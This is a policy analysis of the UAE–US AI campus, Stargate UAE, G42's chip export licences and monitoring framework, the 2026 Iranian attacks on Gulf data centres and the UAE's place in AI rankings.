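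The matching requirement could be expensive. At the price of $40,000 a chip used earlier, the roughly two million chips needed to fill 5 gigawatts would cost about $80 billion, and a matching set in the United States would cost the same again. But the requirement uses the word "finance", so MGX's money in the American Stargate project or in Aligned Data Centers could count, along with the loans and partners' capital behind it. The White House gave no deadline for either country's half.

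The security promises were even less specific. Five months later, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the governments had still not settled the detailed conditions or how to enforce them. Microsoft and G42 had a binding agreement with financial penalties and arbitration in London, but Chavez found nothing equivalent for the new campus.

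### Stargate UAE

A week after the campus was announced, on 22 May, G42 and five foreign companies announced Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would supply the networking and security equipment. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, joined without a stated task. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026.

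According to Chavez, G42 owns and pays for the site, and its subsidiary Khazna probably designs and builds it. The Emirati side provides the land, money, buildings and power, while American companies supply the chips, models and cloud software.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* adds that Emirati investors would also put money into Stargate in the United States, and that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Residents could already use ChatGPT, and the company did not explain what this would add. OpenAI also described the programme behind the project as a way to help governments build sovereign AI. That stretches the term, because the cluster runs an American company's closed models on American chips, and another American company helps to operate it.

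### Who may use the computing power

Officials said on 15 May that the campus's computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, that run the largest cloud services. G42 has its own cloud business, Core42, so it could qualify as an approved provider, but the US Commerce Department did not name it as one.

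The figures for chip imports come only from leaks. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Reuters' sources had described a draft agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the UAE. G42 would also have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home.

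Over the life of the deal, G42's one-fifth share could equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, according to the Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025). That is three to five times the 320,000 chips that G42 could have sought as an approved operator under the January rule. The Trump administration was offering G42 a larger allowance than Biden's officials had been ready to consider, though not a wholly different kind of deal. Both governments left the draft open to change, and neither has published a final split.

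On these terms, most of the campus does not count as Emirati capability, because an American tenant decides what to train or run on its share, and the Emirati state can't use that share to build its own models. The campus is in Abu Dhabi, a state-linked company owns it, and the government gains rent, experience in building data centres and some bargaining power. If G42's one-fifth share of the chips applies to the whole campus, at most about 1 gigawatt would be under Emirati control, and G42 could rent some of that to foreign customers too.

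Even a small part of a gigawatt would give Emirati researchers a great deal of computing power. MBZUAI's institute used about 6 million H200 chip-hours for the final training runs of all six K2 Horizon models. A GB300 chip does arithmetic roughly two and a half times as fast as an H200, so 35,000 GB300s could in principle repeat all those runs in about three days. How much the campus helps the UAE's own models depends mostly on whether G42 uses its chips for them or sells the computing time to someone else.

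### How the 35,000 licensed chips compare with a gigawatt

The United States took months after the ceremony to approve the chip exports. In October 2025, after the Emiratis had agreed to matching investments of an undisclosed size, it licensed exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle and left out G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 got its own approval on 19 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 could buy the equivalent of "up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300s. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, received the same allowance. Both figures are limits on purchases and don't show how many chips were delivered.

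To see how much of the campus this would fill, start from the power that one chip needs. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips that draw roughly 140 kilowatts:

140 kilowatts ÷ 72 chips ≈ 1.9 kilowatts per chip

Cooling, power conversion and storage add perhaps a quarter in a hot climate, which brings the figure to about 2.4 kilowatts per chip. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article in an American law and policy journal, gives a higher one of 35,000 chips in a 100-megawatt centre, or about 2.9 kilowatts each.

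| Power per chip, with overheads | Chips in 200 MW | Chips in 1 GW | Power for 35,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 kW (Middle East Institute) | 100,000 | 500,000 | 70 MW |
| 2.4 kW (from the rack) | 83,000 | 417,000 | 84 MW |
| 2.9 kW (Just Security) | 70,000 | 350,000 | 100 MW |

The chips licensed for G42 would therefore fill between a third and a half of the first 200 megawatts, 7–10% of Stargate UAE, and less than 2% of the campus. They would still provide about twelve times the computing power Microsoft had brought into the country under its Biden-era licences.

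Chavez gives a much lower figure of about 100,000 GB300s for the whole first gigawatt. That would mean 10 kilowatts per chip, which is too much to be explained by any plausible overhead. The figure fits 200 megawatts almost exactly, so it probably refers to the first stage of Stargate UAE and was mistakenly applied to the full gigawatt. Chavez's cost estimate of $14.4 billion for the gigawatt is probably too low as well, because the chips alone would cost $14–20 billion at $40,000 each.

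A smaller doubt is whether the licence counts single chips or modules. Nvidia also uses the GB300 name for a module that carries two of these chips, so if the licence counts modules, G42 could buy 70,000 chips. The Commerce Department wrote of "Blackwell chips", which suggests it meant single chips, and both published estimates assume so.

The calculation also shows how far the campus depended on later decisions in Washington. At 500,000 chips a year, filling 5 gigawatts would take three and a half to five years. G42's own quota of 100,000 would fill only 200–290 megawatts a year, and the first licence was for about a third of one year's quota. These chips may not have been for G42's own use, because G42 said in its press release, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, the cluster it was building for OpenAI.

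### The monitoring system

The November licence came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. The Middle East Institute supports the exports but asked the department to publish the requirements so that investors and other governments could plan around them.

G42 had by then told Semafor about several of its precautions. It kept computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems so that hackers could not reach one through the other, and it barred Chinese nationals from working at the centres. It also monitored how much computing each customer used, to spot anyone who might be training a model powerful enough to worry the US government.

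On 23 February 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious "assurance compute framework" that would give officials a continuous view of American chips in its data centres. It centres on a "common operating picture", a shared record of where each chip is, who controls it and what it is licensed for. The chips would sit inside a Regulated Technology Environment, a closed part of the data centre with screened staff, logged access and separate networks. G42 also wants to use cryptography to track the computing itself, down to individual tokens.

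G42 has not published its methods, but there are well-known ways to do each of these. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that nobody can copy and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. To track use, the operator can keep a log in which each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so an auditor can detect if anyone later deletes or changes an entry.

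A system like this would quickly reveal smuggled chips, but a Chinese developer that rented chips through a front company in a third country would look like any other customer in the log. Catching such a developer still depends on the G42 employees who check customers' identities.

There is little evidence that the framework works. G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" it. According to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026), Jacob Helberg, the State Department's undersecretary for economic affairs, told a House committee that it was a pilot for a voluntary model that "could allow" American policymakers full transparency. The UAE Embassy is less careful, writing that the system already "gives US partners real-time, verifiable visibility" and that G42 tracks every token. G42 said in a November 2025 press release that its licence built on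 a common operating picture, three months before it announced that it intended to create one.

G42's promise and Helberg's praise are on record, but the claim that the system works comes from parties that benefit from it. No independent test is public, and the CSIS scholars visited in late 2024, too early to cover the system. *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, raises another problem: the company that wants the chips would be setting the standard for whether it is fit to have them.

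The voluntary system became more important in July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into A:5, the group of closest partners for export purposes. Just Security argued that month that the change also ended the conditions in earlier licences, including the limits on remote access from China.

### The case for the deal

Supporters' first argument is about money. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, said in a remark the embassy quotes on its website that he did not know how the United States could win in AI without partners that have capital and energy and reinvest "dollar for dollar" in America. McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because American data centres are very expensive and the UAE had promised to help pay for them. Chavez answers that the dependence can be mutual, and that Gulf money may influence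 American export policy as well as the companies that take it.

The energy argument for the campus is that the UAE can soon supply gigawatts at one site, while many American projects wait for a grid connection. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, praised the country for this at an event in the UAE's pavilion, according to the AAP press release *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*. The advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Just Security's model of data-centre costs, published earlier by two of the article's contributors, puts the time to connect a 100-megawatt centre at about 22 months in the UAE before the war with Iran, against 24 in the United States. Two months is a small gain for the trouble of building abroad, although the gap could well be wider for a site of several gigawatts.

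The strategic argument is the strongest of the three. If American companies build the Gulf's data centres, their software becomes the standard there and in the African and Asian markets that the centres serve, and Huawei loses the chance to repeat its success in 5G. Critics can reply that Washington could have demanded more because the UAE had no other source of chips in 2025, but this reply weakens with time. Chavez, who criticises the missing safeguards at length, still thinks that leaving these markets to China would be worse, and warns that the chance to set terms may be closing as Chinese chips improve.

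The US government also has less leverage after the chips are sold. It can refuse a shipment beforehand, but once the campus is full, it can only threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, which would hurt OpenAI and Oracle as well as G42.

### The case against

Critics worry most that China could gain use of the chips, by smuggling them or renting them remotely. Even one percent of 500,000 chips a year would be 5,000, more than TII used to train Falcon-180B, and each is several times as fast as TII's were. Chavez also warns of "drift", in which an operator adds a few thousand chips, then more cooling, then another building, each of them permissible, until the site is much larger than the one officials assessed.

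The government replies that the Emiratis have acted when asked. Helberg told the committee that they had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China, and that the United States has similar concerns about most of its partners, including Canada. Supporters can add that a few dozen buildings in Abu Dhabi are easier to monitor than thousands of small buyers across Asia. That is a fair argument about smuggling, but it doesn't address remote use.

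Another objection is that the campus would place so much computing power in an absolute monarchy with a record of spying on its critics. Nobody has shown that Stargate UAE has a clause like the reported ban on surveillance in Microsoft's agreement with G42. The state could also seize the buildings in a crisis, and Chavez argues that a host country's power over physical property may ultimately matter more than American rules. The usual answers are that American companies run the machines and that a seizure would leave Abu Dhabi with ageing chips it could not replace. The matching requirement is also meant to help, since every gigawatt built in the Gulf should be matched by one in the United States. These are reasonable answers to the risk of seizure, but they do little to protect Emirati dissidents from surveillance, since G42's own fifth of the chips would not be under an American operator.

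### The Trump family's crypto business

The most damaging criticism concerns payments to the president's family. Four days before Trump took office in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoun signed a deal with Eric Trump to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). The public learned of it a year later. The Senate Banking Democrats, citing The Wall Street Journal, write that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

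In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would pay for its $2 billion stake in the Binance exchange with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin keeps the dollars that buyers hand over and earns interest on them. At 4%, $2 billion brings in $80 million a year while the tokens stay in circulation. The senators cite a Bloomberg estimate that about $30 million of that would go to the Trump family. Within weeks of the announcement, the administration withdrew the January rule and agreed to the campus.

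According to Fortune (2026), World Liberty called any link between the investment and the chip decisions "100% false", and a White House spokeswoman said that the president's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters that he did not know about the stake and that his family was handling it.

No one disputes the payments in these replies. The evidence that the payments bought anything is circumstantial, and there is also evidence against it. G42 waited six months after the ceremony for a licence, received about a third of the yearly quota in the draft, and got exactly as much as Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Microsoft and Nvidia also had their own reasons to oppose the January rule. But an official can have a conflict of interest without striking a bargain. The man asking for the chips had become the largest outside investor in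 the president's family company, and the public did not know this when the agreement was made.

The connection is also a risk for the UAE, because much of what it gained in 2025 depends on executive decisions that a later administration can reverse. The crypto deal gives a hostile Congress a reason to push for a reversal.

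## Chips, war and a changed building plan, 2026

At the start of 2026 G42 had a licence for up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips and a building site near Abu Dhabi. By December it could import such chips without a licence, at least until April 2027, and the first two buildings on the site were finished. In between, Iran had damaged other data centres in the country, and officials were reconsidering whether to put 5 gigawatts of computing in one place.

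### Pax Silica and the first attacks

On 14 January the UAE signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative to secure the supply of AI chips, computing power and critical minerals. The UAE Embassy lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands as other members. Some of them make chips or chip-making machines that the United States cannot easily replace, while the UAE offers mainly capital, energy and land. Two years earlier, the chairman of a congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42, so membership showed how far relations had improved. But the declaration did not change any export rules, and G42 still needed licences.

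In February the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

Cloud companies normally keep copies of customers' data in several buildings in the same region, so a fire or power cut in one does not stop the service. This works when buildings fail one at a time, but an attacker with enough missiles can hit several within days. In the summer Just Security wrote that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles had hit its data centres in Bahrain again after a ceasefire collapsed. In September Amazon was still reporting disrupted services in the region.

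In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, as a possible target. The video showed a map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war. The location had not been public, but a building site this large is hard to hide for long, and analysts were soon following its progress in satellite images.

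### The first chips arrive

In May, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and that more were coming. He gave no number. According to Just Security, G42 had received only this batch when the export rules changed in July, eight months after the US government approved the sale.

The May chips also arrived before the campus buildings were ready. Khazna, G42's data centre company, did not finish the first two until December, so the chips probably went into another data centre or into storage. Storage would be expensive, because a chip that stays competitive for about five years loses a tenth of its useful life in six months.

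### What the July rule permits, and for whom

On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into A:5, the export group that contains many NATO members and other close allies. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) bases the decision on the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including the strikes on Iran. The war therefore helped G42 get chips, although it also put the campus in danger. The UAE reaffirmed its promise to match its AI data centres with investments in American ones.

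The rule, published in full in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), makes the Emirati government and approved companies eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The exception lets exporters ship certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and nuclear power without applying for a licence each time, if they meet conditions such as keeping records. The rule also lifts several restrictions on American help with Emirati missile and drone programmes.

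AI chips are more restricted. A:5 membership would normally have ended the licence requirement for them, but the department kept it for the UAE, exempting only listed recipients. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 can't import chips without a licence and then pass them on to an unlisted Emirati firm.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? |
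|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud business, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX | No, but the department will "favorably review" licence applications | No |
| Other companies | No, unless the department approves them | No, unless the department approves them |

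The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. The leaked 2025 draft had allowed 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42, but neither figure is in the final text. For the listed companies, the growth of the campus now depends more on money, Nvidia's output and the war than on approval of each shipment.

The rule does not name TII or MBZUAI, which train the country's best-known models. TII belongs to a government council, but the rule does not count state-owned corporations or bodies that depend on government grants as agencies, so it is unclear whether either institute qualifies. Both can still rent computing power from Core42.

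Lawyers and critics described the rule very differently. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, stresses that the rule does not generally ease exports of AI chips to the UAE. Just Security called G42's new access "near-unfettered" and wrote that the company could now buy millions of chips. Most Emirati companies do still need a licence, but the exempt companies are the ones building the large data centres, so Just Security's description is closer to the rule's practical effect on chip exports. "Near-unfettered" still goes too far, because G42's exemption has an end date and does not override the separate American controls on dangerous uses and users.

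### The price of G42's exemption

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they must apply to keep their exemption. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. A company could satisfy it by registering in the United States, moving its headquarters there or selling most of its shares to Americans.

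Just Security cites a pledge, reportedly made by Emirati officials, that G42 would become an American company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). That would be a much smaller step than giving up a majority.

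The condition is hard for a country that wants sovereign AI, because G42, its national champion, may have to give up majority Emirati ownership to keep importing chips freely. Abu Dhabi could probably keep much of its influence through a large minority stake, its control of the land and electricity, and its role as a major customer. But American courts and regulators would have more authority over the company, which Just Security counts among the few things the United States gained from the decision.

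Freifeld (2026) reported other objections in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*. The UAE became the only A:5 member outside the international export control groups, in which governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods. Israel and Saudi Arabia were not in A:5. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the department was favouring companies run by a royal who had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. A former Commerce official said the administration would no longer have room to debate licences for companies like G42. Ending that debate shortens delays but also removes the point at which officials from other departments could object.

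*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security. His company gains directly from the decision, so his assurance carries limited weight by itself. But he has a reason to keep standards high, because the department can refuse to renew the exemption in April.

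Emirati government agencies can now import AI chips without a licence. This also raises a concern about surveillance, because Washington could have used licence terms to ban the agencies from using the chips against critics. G42's agreement with Microsoft reportedly includes such a ban, but it covers shared technology, not chips that an Emirati ministry buys for itself.

### A joint military task force

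Also in July, the UAE and US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, set up Task Force Talon Synapse in Abu Dhabi. It brings together American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity to work on intelligence, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional threats. The UAE Embassy calls it the world's first two-country military task force for speeding up the use of AI.

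The embassy gives no staff numbers, budget or results, so the task force is better evidence of closer military relations than of any new capability. Its work on critical infrastructure could help defend data centres, for example with software that combines radar and other sensor data to spot incoming drones sooner. The task force also ties the UAE's AI work more closely to the American military, whose presence is one reason Iran attacks the country.

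### From one campus to several sites

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. The single site would probably become a network of data centres across the country, with better protection against drones and missiles. Officials had begun the review soon after the Iranian attacks started.

The report rests on six people who spoke anonymously, among them an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions. Not all of them supported every detail:

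- Four of the six said that the campus would probably become a network of sites, and that officials were considering air defences and some underground construction.
- Three said that the redesign included interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them electronically.
- Two said that the first phase would continue with some changes for protection, and that the rest would probably spread over several locations. They added that officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.
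- One mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup systems for power and cooling.

Reuters could not establish how close the Emirati authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to costs and construction time. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned and its details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

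G42's reply does not contradict the report. The sources themselves said the first phase was going ahead, and a company that continuously reviews its plans may well be considering other sites. Given the range of sources, officials were probably discussing dispersal seriously, but it is much less certain that they had decided on it. The evidence is weakest for the mountain sites.

Dispersal would limit the damage from one successful attack, but every site would still be in range. All of the UAE is within a few hundred kilometres of Iran, and the mountains of the northern emirate of Ras Al Khaimah are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Putting chips inside rock protects them from most weapons. However, nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 200-megawatt underground centre would have to pump almost 200 megawatts of heat to the surface. Its coolers, power lines and substations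 would remain exposed, and without them the chips would have to shut down.

Dispersal would make very large training runs harder without ruling them out. Serving a finished model to users suits scattered sites, because each request needs only a few chips. Training one model across sites is harder, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data throughout the run. In such a small country, distance is less of an obstacle than the cost of links that can carry enough data. But if the UAE divided the remaining 4 gigawatts among, say, eight sites, each could hold about 200,000 GB300-class chips, roughly 50 times the number that trained Falcon-180B.

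### Chinese customers and the November rule

When the July rule exempted some companies from needing licences, it also removed the limits that earlier licences had placed on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the UAE. On 19 November the Commerce Department closed much of this gap for data centres everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

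The new requirement applies to G42 despite its exemption, because the department placed it among the controls on uses and users, which the July text expressly left in force. It also applies after delivery, so if Core42 began renting a large number of chips to a Chinese developer next year, it would need a licence even though it had imported the chips legally. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

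Chinese companies can still use Emirati chips in some ways. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese social media company could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi to choose which videos its users see. The rule also doesn't cover smaller amounts of computing. The operator must identify its customers and their indirect owners, but a front company in a third country can still deceive it. This gives G42 a legal reason to finish the chip-tracking system it promised in February.

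The department named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where buyers are more likely to pass chips on, and required licences for shipments there, with an exception for American companies. It did not name the UAE, which suggests that Washington either trusted Emirati controls more or valued the relationship more. But the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the UAE's place in A:5 depends partly on how its companies deal with Chinese customers.

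The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Officials had promised a replacement, but in July Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis. Access to chips will probably still depend on separate arrangements with each country, which suits the UAE because its government is rich and has many contacts in Washington.

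### Two finished buildings

On 8 December Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts of the campus. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings were entering commissioning and that crews were mobilising for the next phase. Khazna was also about to hand over a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). The two projects add up to the 300 megawatts in MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

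After the building is finished, a site of this size usually needs months of work before customers can use it, even though some of the steps can overlap. During commissioning, engineers test the power supply, backup systems and cooling, often with electric heaters in place of servers. Technicians then install the racks, connect tens of thousands of cables, and run the chips under full load to find faulty ones.

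The buildings also need chips, and the 35,000 allowed by G42's licence of November 2025 would fill at most half of them. The July rule removed that limit for G42 and its American partners, but Khazna's announcement is about construction and does not show that the chips have arrived. The 200 megawatts, which are 4% of the planned campus, are best counted as capacity under test.

In June, the first phase was still due to be operating before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Because commissioning only starts in December, Khazna will probably miss that date for most of the capacity, though it might switch on some racks in time. A delay of a few months would be modest for a wartime building site. If the first 200 megawatts are working by March 2027, they will have taken about 22 months from the announcement in May 2025,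 which is as long as a 100-megawatt centre in the UAE took on average before the war.

At the pre-war pace of building, Khazna must have started the Ajman centre well before the first Iranian attack, so the centre is not evidence of the new dispersal plan. The plan will be easier to judge when G42 chooses sites for the 4 gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE, since the sources expected Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, to stay where it is.

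### Whether the Gulf is still a safe place to build

Gulf governments had long presented their countries as safe havens in an unstable region, but by the end of March the war had reached business there. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat who handled the Arabian Peninsula under President Biden, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for these countries. It is less clear whether the risk is high enough to keep companies away, and their actions are better evidence of that than their statements.

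The American partners had not abandoned the campus. Nvidia's chips arrived in May, a month after Iran's video, and construction continued. The partners are risking less than they appear to be, because G42 owns and pays for the site. Its first gigawatt will cost about $30 billion, and Abu Dhabi would bear most of the loss if a missile hit the campus. OpenAI and Oracle would lose computing power they had counted on, though they have other data centres. Their decision to stay shows that they want the capacity on these terms, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would build there with their own money.

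Amazon, which did own data centres in the Gulf, had still not fully restored its services there six months after the strikes. Any cloud company planning to build in the region now has to assume it may lose several sites at once, and customers will ask where their backups are.

A fairly small war risk can weaken the financial case for building data centres in the UAE. Just Security modelled a UAE project with a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and an annual war insurance premium of 0.5% of the capital cost. Under those assumptions, its returns would probably fall below those of a similar centre in the United States. For Stargate UAE, the premium would be about $150 million a year. The delay would also turn the UAE's two-month lead in construction time into a four-month lag.

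These figures are assumptions, not prices quoted by an insurer, and the article's authors opposed the July rule. Still, the result is plausible because the UAE's advantage was already small. The result matters most to private companies that can choose where to build. Abu Dhabi wants the campus for reasons besides profit and can accept a lower return.

Investors' behaviour is mixed. MGX put more money into its data centre project near Paris, but it had joined that project in 2025, before the war, so this is weak evidence that investors are leaving the UAE. In December, Centix Global AI signed a framework agreement for a 200-megawatt campus in Al-Ain, an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026). The company still wants to build there, though a framework agreement usually comes well before the financing.

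The war could do more lasting damage to the supply of engineers. One workforce report cited by Just Security estimated that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists had studied in the country, against nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel. Israel's technology industry has lost people during its wars, but most of its specialists have family and citizenship there, while most of those in the UAE are foreigners with a home elsewhere. Air defences and thick concrete can protect chips, but researchers choosing between Abu Dhabi and London will also consider the risk of missile strikes.

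## How the UAE ranks at the end of 2026

Rankings published since 2024 place the UAE anywhere from first to 55th in the world in AI, depending on what they measure. The UAE does much better on how many people use AI and how its government's plans are graded than on counts of chips, models and researchers.

### Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The most quoted index is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses to compare 36 countries. The UAE came fifth in the November 2024 edition, with 22.72 points based on 2023 data, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE ranks 5th in new HAI global AI Index*. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024, and the UAE fell to eighth, with 16.06 points, as Ullah reported in *US tops 2025 AI rankings*. Ray and colleagues' 2026 study for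 the Atlantic Council still gave the earlier ranking of fifth. Stanford plans another update by the end of 2026.

The index combines 42 indicators, including research papers, private investment and hiring. Because each has its own units, Stanford's team first converts them all to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)

Counts of notable AI models show how this works. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), American developers released 59 in 2025, Chinese developers 35, South Korean developers 8 and British developers 1. If the lowest figure is zero, the United States scores 100, China 59, South Korea 14 and Britain 2. The team then takes a weighted average of all the indicators. The United States leads on so many indicators that most other countries are close together near the bottom.

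In the 2025 edition the United States had 78.60 points, China 36.95 and India 21.59. The next seven countries, from South Korea in fourth place to Canada in tenth, were within 1.7 points of each other. The UAE, in eighth, was 0.02 points ahead of Japan and 0.58 behind Britain in fifth. If all 42 indicators had equal weight, a gain of 25 points on one would have lifted the UAE to fifth.

The fall from fifth to eighth is also poor evidence of decline, because Stanford changed the indicators between editions. The 2024 edition ranked Britain third and India fourth for 2023. The 2025 edition ranked them sixth and seventh for the same year, according to figures in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. If a change of method can move two countries by three places, it could account for the UAE's whole drop. The default weights also rest on the Stanford team's judgement,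 and users can change them on Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page. It is safest to place the UAE in a group of about seven countries far behind the United States and China.

### The Atlantic Council's 17.3 out of 25

The Atlantic Council's score is easier to check because Ray and colleagues published its components. They graded 14 metrics from 1 ("very limited") to 5 ("leading"), averaged the grades within each of five pillars, and added the averages.

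| Pillar | Metrics and grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision | Long-term vision statement 5; handling of geopolitical competition 3 | 4.0 |
| Governance capacity | Institutional agility 3.5; ethics guidelines 2.5; regulatory clarity 3 | 3.0 |
| Human capital | Training programmes 4; immigration routes 4; AI talent pool 2 | 3.3 |
| Innovation ecosystem | Start-ups 4.5; venture funding 4; research and development 3 | 3.8 |
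| Industrial capacity | Public–private partnerships 4; data-centre capacity 3; energy and water 2.5 | 3.2 |

The total of 17.3 makes the UAE an "advanced" AI power, one class below "frontier".

The pillars have equal weight, but strategic vision has only two metrics instead of the three set out in the method, so each of those two counts for more. The UAE's vision statement got full marks and added 2.5 points to its total, while data-centre capacity added 1.0 of a possible 1.7. Eight of the 14 metrics grade plans, policies or institutions, and they account for 11 of the UAE's 17.3 points.

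Different choices give different totals, each rescaled to 25:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| As published | 17.3 |
| All 14 metrics weighted equally | 17.1 |
| Strategic vision left out | 16.7 |
| Model quality added as a sixth pillar, graded 2 | 16.1 |
| Model quality given half the total weight, graded 2 | 13.7 |
| Only talent pool, research and data-centre capacity | 13.3 |

The UAE gets a 2 for model quality relative to the frontier, because its best model, K2 Horizon, trails both the leading Chinese open models and the best closed ones. It would deserve a higher grade if measured against all countries, since most have no competitive model. A grade of 4 would raise the total to 17.8.

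Changing the weights of the five pillars makes little difference. All five averages lie between 3 and 4, so the total stays between 15 and 20 whatever the weights. The UAE drops a class only if the weights heavily favor what the country has already built or trained. An "advanced" rating is therefore fair for a country with good plans, plenty of money and middling capability. It doesn't show how the UAE ranks against other countries, because the study is the first in a series and the council had no scores for them.

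Google funded the study and the UAE embassy funds the centre's other work, but the council's policy gives it sole control over the content. Some of the evidence, including a Google training programme and the UAE AI Office's own count of chief AI officers, still came from interested parties. The low grades for talent, ethics guidelines, and energy and water suggest that the funding did not lead to uniform praise. Any influence on the choice of what to grade would be harder to detect.

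### Ambition, readiness and safeguards

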